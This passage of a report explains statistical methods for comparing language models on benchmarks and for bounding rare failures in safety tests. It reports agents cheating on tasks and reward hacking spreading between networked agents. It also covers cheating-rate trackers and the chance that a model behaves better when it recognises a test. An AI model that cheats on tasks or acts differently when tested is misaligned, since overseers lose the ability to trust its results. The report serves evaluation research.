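Correlations of this size are realistic. Wang measured paired comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which happens when the correlation is about 0.5. By this rule of thumb, the standard error for a comparison with GPT-5's run on 477 tasks is about 2 points, so another model would have to score about 4 points higher or lower to be significantly different. GPT-5's published lead over Claude Opus 4.1 was 0.4 points, which would have been too small to show which model is better at this kind of work even if OpenAI had run all 500 tasks.

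An evaluator who can't test models on every item should therefore give them all the same random selection. Using results from five benchmarks, Fisch and colleagues compared this with drawing a separate random selection for each model. Sharing the selection made almost no difference to the precision of a single model's score, but it gave clearly narrower intervals for the difference between two newly tested models.

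### Paired tests

Pairing works because it removes item difficulty from the comparison. The evaluator subtracts B's result from A's on each item, then calculates the mean and standard error of the differences. An item that both models pass or both fail contributes a zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that pairing has to be part of the experiment from the start, because nobody can reconstruct the paired standard error from two published averages.

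The two models that passed 53 and 46 of the same 70 items illustrate the warning. These totals are compatible with very different results:

| | Only A passed | Only B passed | Lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent disagreement | 12 | 5 | 10 points | 5.8 points |
| One-sided disagreement | 7 | 0 | 10 points | 3.6 points |

A's lead is not statistically significant in the first case but clearly is in the second. A reader who sees only 75.7% and 65.7% can't tell which case applies.

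Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation for every important comparison. If two developers publish only their own scores and standard errors, a reader can still calculate the standard error of the difference by taking the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. An unpaired test based on this figure is valid even if the developers used different random subsets of the items, but it is less likely than a paired test to detect a real difference.

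Repeating trials helps a paired comparison more than it helps a single score. Once pairing has removed much of the variation in difficulty, Wang found, most of the noise that remains is typically prediction noise, and averaging reduces that. Wang gives approximate figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
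|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Miller also provides a formula for how many items a paired comparison needs:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance of the difference between the models' average scores on an item, σ² is each model's prediction noise, and K is its number of trials per item. For 5% significance and 80% power, the first bracket is 1.96 + 0.84.

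Miller's example, which has no prediction noise, gives 969 as the number of items needed to detect a three-point difference. This is too high because the paper uses a paired variance of 1/9, while two models with variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 have a paired variance of 1/12. The correct number is about 727, which is still more items than SWE-bench Verified or GPQA-Diamond contains. With 198 items and the prediction noise from the earlier example, running ten trials per item instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.

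### Items that come in groups

These formulas assume that items are drawn independently, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items, called clusters. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may miss most of them, so they carry less information than a dozen unrelated questions.

Miller's correction adds a term to the squared standard error. For every two items in the same cluster, it multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall average. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If all items in a cluster have the same result, each cluster counts as one observation. A paired comparison applies the same correction to the item-by-item differences between the two models' scores.

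Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (school reading tests) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (translated maths problems) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |

Correcting for clustering made DROP's standard error three times as large, so its 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. The correction barely mattered for RACE-H, so estimating its size requires the scores as well as the number of items per cluster.

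Clustering can change which model appears to be better. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, whose scores on three benchmarks differ as follows:

| Benchmark | Items | Galleon minus Dreadnought | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | +2.5 points | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −3.1 points | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | −2.7 points | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought beats Galleon on two of the three benchmarks, both by larger margins than Galleon's lead on MATH, but only the MATH difference is statistically significant. MGSM's 2,500 items are 250 problems repeated in several languages, so they are not independent. If they were, Dreadnought's lead there would be significant even in an unpaired test.

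Missing items can also be clustered. If one of the 12 projects behind SWE-bench Verified no longer installs, many tasks may disappear at once. With so few sources, the number an evaluation covers matters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies the finite-population correction to the sources and finds that the correction is important whenever an evaluation uses a sizeable share of those available. Its SWE-bench designs used between 29% and 80% of the eligible projects.

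### Fewer than a few hundred items

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The approximation can be poor with few items. If a model passes 19 of 20 items, the usual interval runs from 85% to 105%. If it passes all 20, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the model could never fail. The same problem occurs when a safety test finds no failures.

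Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each, simulated 200 benchmark runs at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They repeated the experiment five times. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

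Two alternatives did well at every size. The first is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. If a model passes a share p of n items and z is 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

This moves the centre of the interval towards 50% and keeps both ends between 0 and 100%. The second is a Bayesian interval, calculated by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely and then updating on the results. After S passes in n items, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 19 passes in 20, the Wilson interval is 76% to 99% and the Bayesian interval is almost identical. The "exact" method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 produces intervals that contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, but they are wider than necessary.

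Bowyer and colleagues found similar failures in comparisons. When models A and B have answered different items, or only their averages are public, the normal interval for the difference contains the true value far less often than it should on small benchmarks. For this case they recommend drawing a few thousand values from each model's Beta distribution and subtracting B's from A's. The share of positive differences is the probability that A is better, given the assumptions. For paired results, they simulated models that tend to pass the same items, and again only the Bayesian intervals were reliable with few items. On clustered items, Miller's correction did not fix the normal interval, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at all sizes.

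The Bayesian methods had a built-in advantage in the main experiments, because the simulated accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the methods assume. Bowyer and colleagues also tried models that were mostly good or mostly bad, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones, especially on small benchmarks. At 100 items and a middling score, a normal interval that covers 92.5% instead of 95% is about a tenth too narrow, which would rarely change a conclusion. At 20 items, or with a score near 0 or 100%, the error is serious. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no number of items above which the normal approximation is safe.

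*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports a broader comparison of methods, run to choose the defaults for evalstats, a free program that analyses evaluation results. The simulations covered 15 to 100 items, with pass rates from 2% to 98% and some very lopsided disagreements between models. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true score.

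For a single pass rate, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, as do Bowyer and colleagues. For paired results, Arawjo recommends an interval by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary item to each kind of disagreement. It had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the Bayesian paired method, and was much faster to compute. The Bayesian method also got worse beyond about 125 items. Another method had even narrower intervals and good coverage on average, but Arawjo rejected it because it covered only 80% in its worst scenario. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly all cases, and for paired pass-or-fail results none reached 95% coverage even at 100 items. Evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

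To test whether two models differ, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which uses only the items that exactly one model passed. If the models were equally good, which one passed each of these items would be like a fair coin toss. The test calculates the probability that such tosses would split more unevenly than the actual results, plus half the probability that they would split exactly as unevenly.

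In the 70-item example, a split of 12 to 5 gives a p-value of 0.10 and a Bonett–Price interval of −2 to 21 points. A split of 7 to 0 gives a p-value of 0.008 and an interval of 2 to 18 points. Ordinary paired standard errors led to the same conclusions in both cases, so with 70 items, having the item results matters more than the choice of method.

### From error bars to ranks

Checking whether two models' error bars overlap is a common but poor way to compare them. For two models with 100 items each and scores near 70%, the 95% intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 18 points apart. A difference of 12.7 points is enough for significance in an unpaired test, and 8 points is enough in a paired test with a correlation of 0.6. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that the models are equal, although intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference.

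Scale Labs' ranking rule relies on overlap, so its leaderboard probably contains ties that a paired test would break. For the tied models at 46% and 44% in the earlier example, the difference would be significant in a paired test if the correlation between their results were above 0.5.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake, because many published error bars are narrower than they assume. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* observes that AI companies' error bars nearly always extend one standard error each way. Such a bar is only about half as long as a 95% interval, so two of them can fail to overlap even when an unpaired test finds no significant difference. Even these bars are unusual, since only 16% of 445 benchmark papers contained any statistical test.

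Wang points out that no single error bar per model can fix this, because the uncertainty in a score difference depends on which two models are compared. Two versions of the same model may agree on almost every item, which would make a one-point difference between them meaningful, while the same difference between unrelated models may be noise.

Ranking models requires many such comparisons at once. Ten models form 45 pairs, and at the 5% level some pairs will look different by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared items. Testing all six pairs found at least one false difference in 19% of 2,000 simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, reduced this to 4%.

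Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 14 subjects. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before the correction and three after it, and one of those three just missed the threshold under another defensible method. The top model led the second by 1.3 points, about one standard error of the difference, which was too little to establish which model was best even with 1,497 shared questions. Pairing the results by question lowered the standard errors but did not change how many pairs of models differed significantly.

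Arawjo considers Bonferroni too strict when all the comparisons use the same items, because their errors are then related. Evalstats uses less strict corrections and groups models into bands when the data do not separate them. Bands summarize close scores more accurately than a numbered list, but a model's band still depends on which other models are compared.

When many scores are close, small errors can reorder the whole ranking. Suppose ten models each have a true accuracy of 70%. If they all answer the same 100 items, and the correlation between any two models' scores is 0.6, the best and worst scores will typically be 9 points apart. If each model answers its own 100 items, the gap will typically be 14 points. In both cases, the models' ranks are due entirely to chance.

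Now suppose nine of the ten models are tested on the same 100 items and the tenth on a different random 100. An easy shared set raises all nine scores relative to the tenth, and a hard one lowers them. Under the normal approximation, the tenth model has about a 24% chance of coming first and the same chance of coming last. Each of the other nine has about an 8% chance of coming first.

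## What a safety test with few or no observed failures can establish

Safety tests count failures, such as a harmful answer or an attempt to cheat on a task. A model's failure rate is the probability that it fails on one trial of a stated kind. The best models now fail so rarely that a test may record only one or two failures, or none, and the usual error bar is unreliable at such low counts. Evaluators can still calculate how high the failure rate could be.

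### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a model has failure rate p and the trials are independent, so that failing one trial makes failing another neither more nor less likely. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A model with a failure rate of 5% would get through 50 trials without failing about 8% of the time, so a clean result on 50 trials doesn't rule out that rate. The zero-failure bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

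(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails none of n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. A model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The bound is roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983.

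The Clopper–Pearson method extends the calculation to tests with some failures. It finds the rate at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is 5%. For one failure, that means solving

(1 − p)^n + n·p·(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05.

| Trials | Bound after 0 failures | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | Failures in a million uses at the zero-failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% | 23.1% | 113,000 |
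| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% | 58,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.91% | 1.2% | 5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% | 1,000 |

The first failure raises the bound by a little more than half, whatever the size of the test. A model that failed once in 520 trials therefore has a much lower bound than one that never failed in 50.

These are one-sided bounds, which allow a 5% chance that the true rate is higher. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% at each end, so its upper end is about 3.7/n when no failures are observed. Two developers with the same result can publish different bounds for this reason alone.

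A low failure percentage can still be worrying, as the last column shows. Even 3,000 trials without a failure are compatible with about 1,000 failures in a million uses, and ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million such trials. The conversion assumes that real uses resemble the test, which they may not. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely cited sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On one measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries.

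A million ordinary conversations would probably produce fewer failures than the column shows, because few of them contain harmful requests. People determined to misuse a model could cause failures at a rate above the bound. Kaur's sample of queries came from ordinary use, so it doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble the prompts such people would write.

### Telling two models apart

A bound limits one model's failure rate, but bounds are a poor way to rank models. If model A has no failures in 50 trials and model B has none in 500, their bounds are 5.8% and 0.6%. The difference comes entirely from the size of the tests, so there is no evidence that B is safer.

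When two models have been tested on the same items, a model with no failures is significantly better by the mid-p version of McNemar's test only if the other failed at least five times. The p-value is 0.06 with four failures and 0.03 with five, whether there are 50 items or 5,000.

Few safety suites are large enough to produce such counts when failures are uncommon. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, simulated eight suites to see how often each would detect that one model fails half as often as another. With a failure rate of 1% for the worse model, the statistical power ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%:

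| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

The suites at the two ends of the range don't count harmful answers. XSTest uses 250 safe requests to test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur included them because developers cite all eight suites to support similar claims, and the calculation uses only the number of prompts and an assumed failure rate. The figures for AdvBench and HarmBench are more relevant to harmful answers. On AdvBench, the expected counts are about five failures for one model and between two and three for the other, and chance could easily reverse that order.

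Reaching 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided one. The first number comes from

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

with p₁ = 1% and p₂ = 0.5%. The models would then have about 37 and 18 failures. At higher failure rates the requirement falls quickly, and for a drop from 8% to 4% the formula gives about 430 prompts. Half of Kaur's eight suites have adequate power at 8%.

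The formula treats the two models' results as unrelated, so it overestimates the number of prompts needed if both models answered the same ones. In the most favourable case, the safer model fails only on prompts where the other model also fails. The variance of the difference is then about a third as large, and roughly 1,230 prompts would be enough, which is still more than twice as many as AdvBench has. Most pairs of models will need a number between 1,230 and the formula's result.

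### How much a clean result should change a reader's mind

A suite that is too small to compare two models may still say something useful about one of them. To measure how much, Kaur sets an elevated failure rate p against an acceptable rate half as high. By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds that the rate is elevated by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result at the elevated rate divided by its chance at the acceptable rate:

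Λ = (1 − p)^n / (1 − p/2)^n ≈ e^(−np/2).

The product np is the number of failures to expect at the elevated rate. A clean result is strong evidence when a reader would have expected several failures, and almost no evidence when the reader would have expected none anyway. For a suite of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench:

| Elevated rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Factor by which a clean result lowers the odds | Clean prompts needed to lower the odds tenfold |
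|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

Kaur uses these numbers to argue against both reading safety benchmarks uncritically and dismissing them as nearly worthless. A clean run on AdvBench is good evidence of safety if an unsafe model would commit the harm once in 100 prompts, but practically no evidence if it would do so once in 100,000. Kaur assumes that an evaluator could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts, and calculates that a clean result can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe when the rate of harm is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Evaluators would then need other evidence, such as results from sampling methods that reach rarer failures. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, because nobody has measured most of the rates.

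How much evidence a reader should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator needs those odds to fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts without a failure if the elevated failure rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

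The choice to compare a failure rate of p with exactly p/2 affects the conclusion about common failures a good deal, but hardly affects the one about rare failures. If the alternative is instead a model that never fails, a run of 520 prompts with no failures lowers the odds of a 1% failure rate by a factor of 186 rather than 13.7. For a 0.1% failure rate, the factor rises only from 1.3 to 1.7.

Kaur reports that at an elevated rate of 1% with 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts. The ratio therefore does not compare evidence for the model with evidence against it. At an elevated rate of 0.1%, one failure does count against the model and raises the odds that it has the elevated rate by a factor of 1.5.

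The same formula covers tests in which people or programs search for failures and adapt to the model's answers. In place of p and p/2, it uses the chance that the search finds a failure in an unsafe model and the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. In Kaur's illustration these are 90% and 10%, and one unsuccessful search lowers the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, as much as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would if p were 0.1%. If both chances were 90%, an unsuccessful search would leave the odds unchanged, because it would be equally likely with either kind of model.

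To estimate how often a search finds a dangerous ability when the model has it, an evaluator needs to run the search on a model known to have that ability. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often the search succeeds on them. The estimate will be too high if the model under test recognizes the test and behaves better than usual. Each search counts as one trial, even if it involves a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

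### When trials are not independent

Everything so far assumes independent trials, but safety suites often contain families of related prompts, such as several paraphrases of one request. A common correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts have an effective sample size of about 274.

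Putting 274 into the zero-failure formula raises the bound from 0.57% to 1.1%. Kaur warns against this shortcut and recommends a method that models the families directly, such as one that gives each family its own failure rate. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives a bound of about 0.8% here. If all ten prompts in a family always had the same result, the suite would amount to 52 trials and the bound would be 5.6%. The bound therefore depends on the correlation within families as well as the number of prompts, and an evaluator can't estimate that correlation from a run with no failures.

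Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that fail is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and users receive individual responses, so the failure rate per response matters too. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total. About half the responses to one of the four prompts were disrupted, so the failures did cluster.

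Agents that work in a shared environment can influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Because one early cheat can lead to many more, the independent unit is the network, and an evaluator who counted each agent as a separate trial would greatly overstate the amount of evidence.

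### Gray Swan's cheating scores

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks. The tracker defines a model's score as the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%.

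Faisal adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs per model, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. The scores of 0.8% and 8.0% fit that design, but 4.1% does not, and neither does the 1.1% scored by another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol. If every scenario had the same number of variants, each would need at least eight to produce the published scores, for a total of 1,000 runs per model. The total could be lower if the number of variants differed between scenarios.

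Suppose it was 1,000, with 40 runs per scenario. The three models then cheated in 8, 41 and 80 runs. What those counts say about other scenarios of the same kind depends on how they were spread:

| Model | Standard error if runs are independent | A bunched pattern with the same score | Standard error if bunched | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | 0.3 points | 8 of 40 runs in one scenario | 0.8 points | 124 |
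| Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | 0.6 points | all 40 runs in one scenario, 1 run in another | 4.0 points | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 0.9 points | all 40 runs in each of two scenarios | 5.5 points | 24 |

If the runs are independent, the 7.2-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon is about eight standard errors, too large to plausibly be due to chance. If the failures are bunched within scenarios, the gap is only 1.3 standard errors, and a different choice of 25 scenarios might have ranked the models differently, however often Gray Swan repeated each one. GPT-6.2 Astra would then have cheated in 1 of 25 scenarios, and by the Clopper–Pearson table it might sometimes cheat in up to 17.6% of similar scenarios.

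The truth is probably between these extremes. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points. About 140 independent runs would produce an interval that wide, as would more runs with partly bunched failures.

If 140 is also roughly right for the other models, GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Neon is about three standard errors, which is good evidence of a real difference. Claude Fable 5.2 falls between them, less than two standard errors from either. The differences at the bottom of the table are much larger. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, which requires cheating in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, so a few unlucky scenarios can't explain it.

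Gray Swan tested all these models on its own scenarios and scored them in one way. Comparing failure rates from different tests is harder.

### When failure rates can be compared at all

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines attack success rates, the share of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave that a judge counts as successful. It argues that these rates support a comparison between models when it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and when each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

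To meet the first condition, an evaluator has to state what counts as a failure, which distribution of prompts the rate refers to, and in what circumstances the attempts take place. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one. No sample size would make that comparison fair. They find similar mismatches are common in published attack success rates.

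If two evaluators draw different prompts at random from the same pool, an ordinary unpaired test can compare their rates. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Gray Swan built their cheating tests from different tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. This doesn't contradict the low scores that some models got from Gray Swan, because the tasks may have offered different opportunities and incentives to cheat.

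Rates can also have different denominators. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites earlier audits that found cheating in 0.3% of all logs from a cybersecurity benchmark and in 3.4% of successful runs, and reports cheating in 37.1% of passes in a new study of 22 models. The 37.1% is higher than the 0.3% partly because it counts only passes. On average, the models passed 41.5% of runs and solved 26.1% without cheating, so they passed by cheating in about 15% of all runs. That is still about 50 times the 0.3%, but the audits also covered different models and detected cheating differently.

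The number of attempts at each prompt matters just as much. If a model fails on 1% of attempts at every prompt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in K attempts at a prompt is 1 − 0.99^K, which is 9.6% for ten attempts and 39% for 50. But a model that always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others also fails on 1% of attempts overall, and the share of prompts with at least one failure stays at 1% however many attempts the evaluator makes. Converting a result from one number of attempts to another therefore requires the failure rate on each prompt, not just the average.

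Chouldechova and colleagues demonstrated this by trying 100 harmful prompts repeatedly at several settings for the randomness of the model's answers. As randomness increased, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but success rates differed much more from prompt to prompt. Two settings can therefore look equally safe after one attempt per prompt and differ after fifty.

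Gray Swan's tracker contains failure rates for different numbers of attempts. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse give the chance of a failure in one attempt, whereas Faisal reports 94.3% over 15 attempts for an Nvidia model on another test. If 94.3% is the chance of at least one failure in 15 independent attempts, the chance per attempt is about 17%. Comparing 94.3% with a one-attempt rate would greatly exaggerate the difference.

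### Judge error and ungraded answers

The second condition, valid measurement, depends largely on the judge, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge's verdict from the true criterion for failure, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer broke a stated policy. Suppose a judge catches a share s of true failures and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable answers. The rate it reports is, on average,

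s·p + f·(1 − p).

When failures are rare, a judge's false flags can outnumber the failures it catches. Suppose two models have true failure rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers. The reported rates are then 1.1% and 1.4%, so the second model's rate appears about a third higher when it is actually five times as high. More than nine in ten of the flags against the safer model are false.

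Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee the right order, because the judge may make more mistakes with one model's style of answer. If it wrongly flags only 0.5% of the second model's acceptable answers, that model's reported failure rate is 0.9%, and the first model appears safer even though it fails five times as often.

Having people check every flag removes many of these false alarms, but it doesn't find the failures the judge missed. A clean result therefore bounds only the rate of failures the judge can catch. If the judge catches 70% of failures, no flags in 520 trials puts an upper bound of 0.57% / 0.7, or about 0.8%, on the overall failure rate.

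The zero-failure bound also applies when reviewers check a sample of the unflagged answers. If they read 300 and find no failures, up to 1% of the unflagged answers could still be failures. In a test with 1,000 runs and 8 confirmed failures, that could mean up to about ten more, which would more than double the count.

Studies of cheating disagree about how much to trust language models as judges. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating with one another and with human review: a judge model, extra tests hidden from the agent, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge model was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that both judge models and human inspection can be unreliable, and instead builds tasks with planted shortcuts whose use a program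 can detect. This should make it easier to count reliably how often agents use the planted shortcuts, although an agent that finds a different loophole could still go undetected. The two findings are compatible if most errors occur in ambiguous cases. When there are only a few failures in total, a handful of ambiguous cases can decide how the models rank.

Ungraded answers can have a similar effect. Suppose a model is tested on 500 prompts, with 2 recorded failures and 10 answers that the judge didn't grade. Leaving out the ungraded answers gives a failure rate of 2 in 490, or 0.4%. The worst-case bounds are 0.4% if all 10 were acceptable and 2.4% if all 10 were failures, so there could be six times as many failures as were recorded. This matters most when a judge model declines to grade harmful text, because the ungraded answers are then the most likely to be failures. If a model has no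 recorded failures on 520 prompts but five answers are ungraded, the upper bound is 0.57% if all five were acceptable and 2.0% if all five were failures.

Readers need the numbers of failures and trials to make such calculations, but developers seldom publish them. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both.

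AISI's latest test of cyberattack abilities, described in its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), used a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models can do but give little evidence of how they behave for public users.

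The zero-failure bound also works for a test in which every run succeeds. At 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra's is at least 76% if the lost run is left out and at least 66% if it counts as a failure. Either way, the results are not good evidence that one model is more capable than the other, but they do show that both models can usually break into this network.

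## Experiments that measure failures too rare for an ordinary benchmark

A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate the rate itself, an evaluator needs to observe some failures. Researchers have done this by running the same prompts many more times, or by making failures artificially common and then correcting the estimate.

### Many answers to the same prompt

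Safety benchmarks usually take one or a few answers per prompt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, compared this with taking more answers per prompt on four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The roughly 225 prompts came from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark organized by type of risk. Each model first answered every prompt three times, with randomness set to zero. In 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, none of the three answers was a failure. Three models failed in about 7% to 11% of their answers, and the fourth in about 32%.

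Three good answers to a prompt are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Broadwater then took 100 answers per prompt at zero randomness, 50 at a moderate setting and 20 at a higher one. Many prompts that had looked safe now produced occasional failures, and the measured failure rates settled only after about 20 to 50 answers. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two, and several models dropped in the ranking.

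Sampling more answers per prompt may not fully explain the new ranking, because it raises the share of prompts with at least one failure but not the average failure rate. Some of the reordering could come from the higher randomness settings or from the change of measure, since Broadwater's benchmark-style scores gave half marks for refusals and partial compliance, while the deeper test counted failures.

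In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had five small open models answer each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times, without using any tricks to get around the models' safeguards. For comparison, they also took one answer per request with randomness turned off.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
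|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were level on single answers but ten points apart after 10,000 answers. With few samples, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 samples per request it had given harmful answers to more.

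The last column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which was another language model. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag 63% of safe requests at least once. The experiment was also expensive because it required more than three million answers per model.

### Importance sampling

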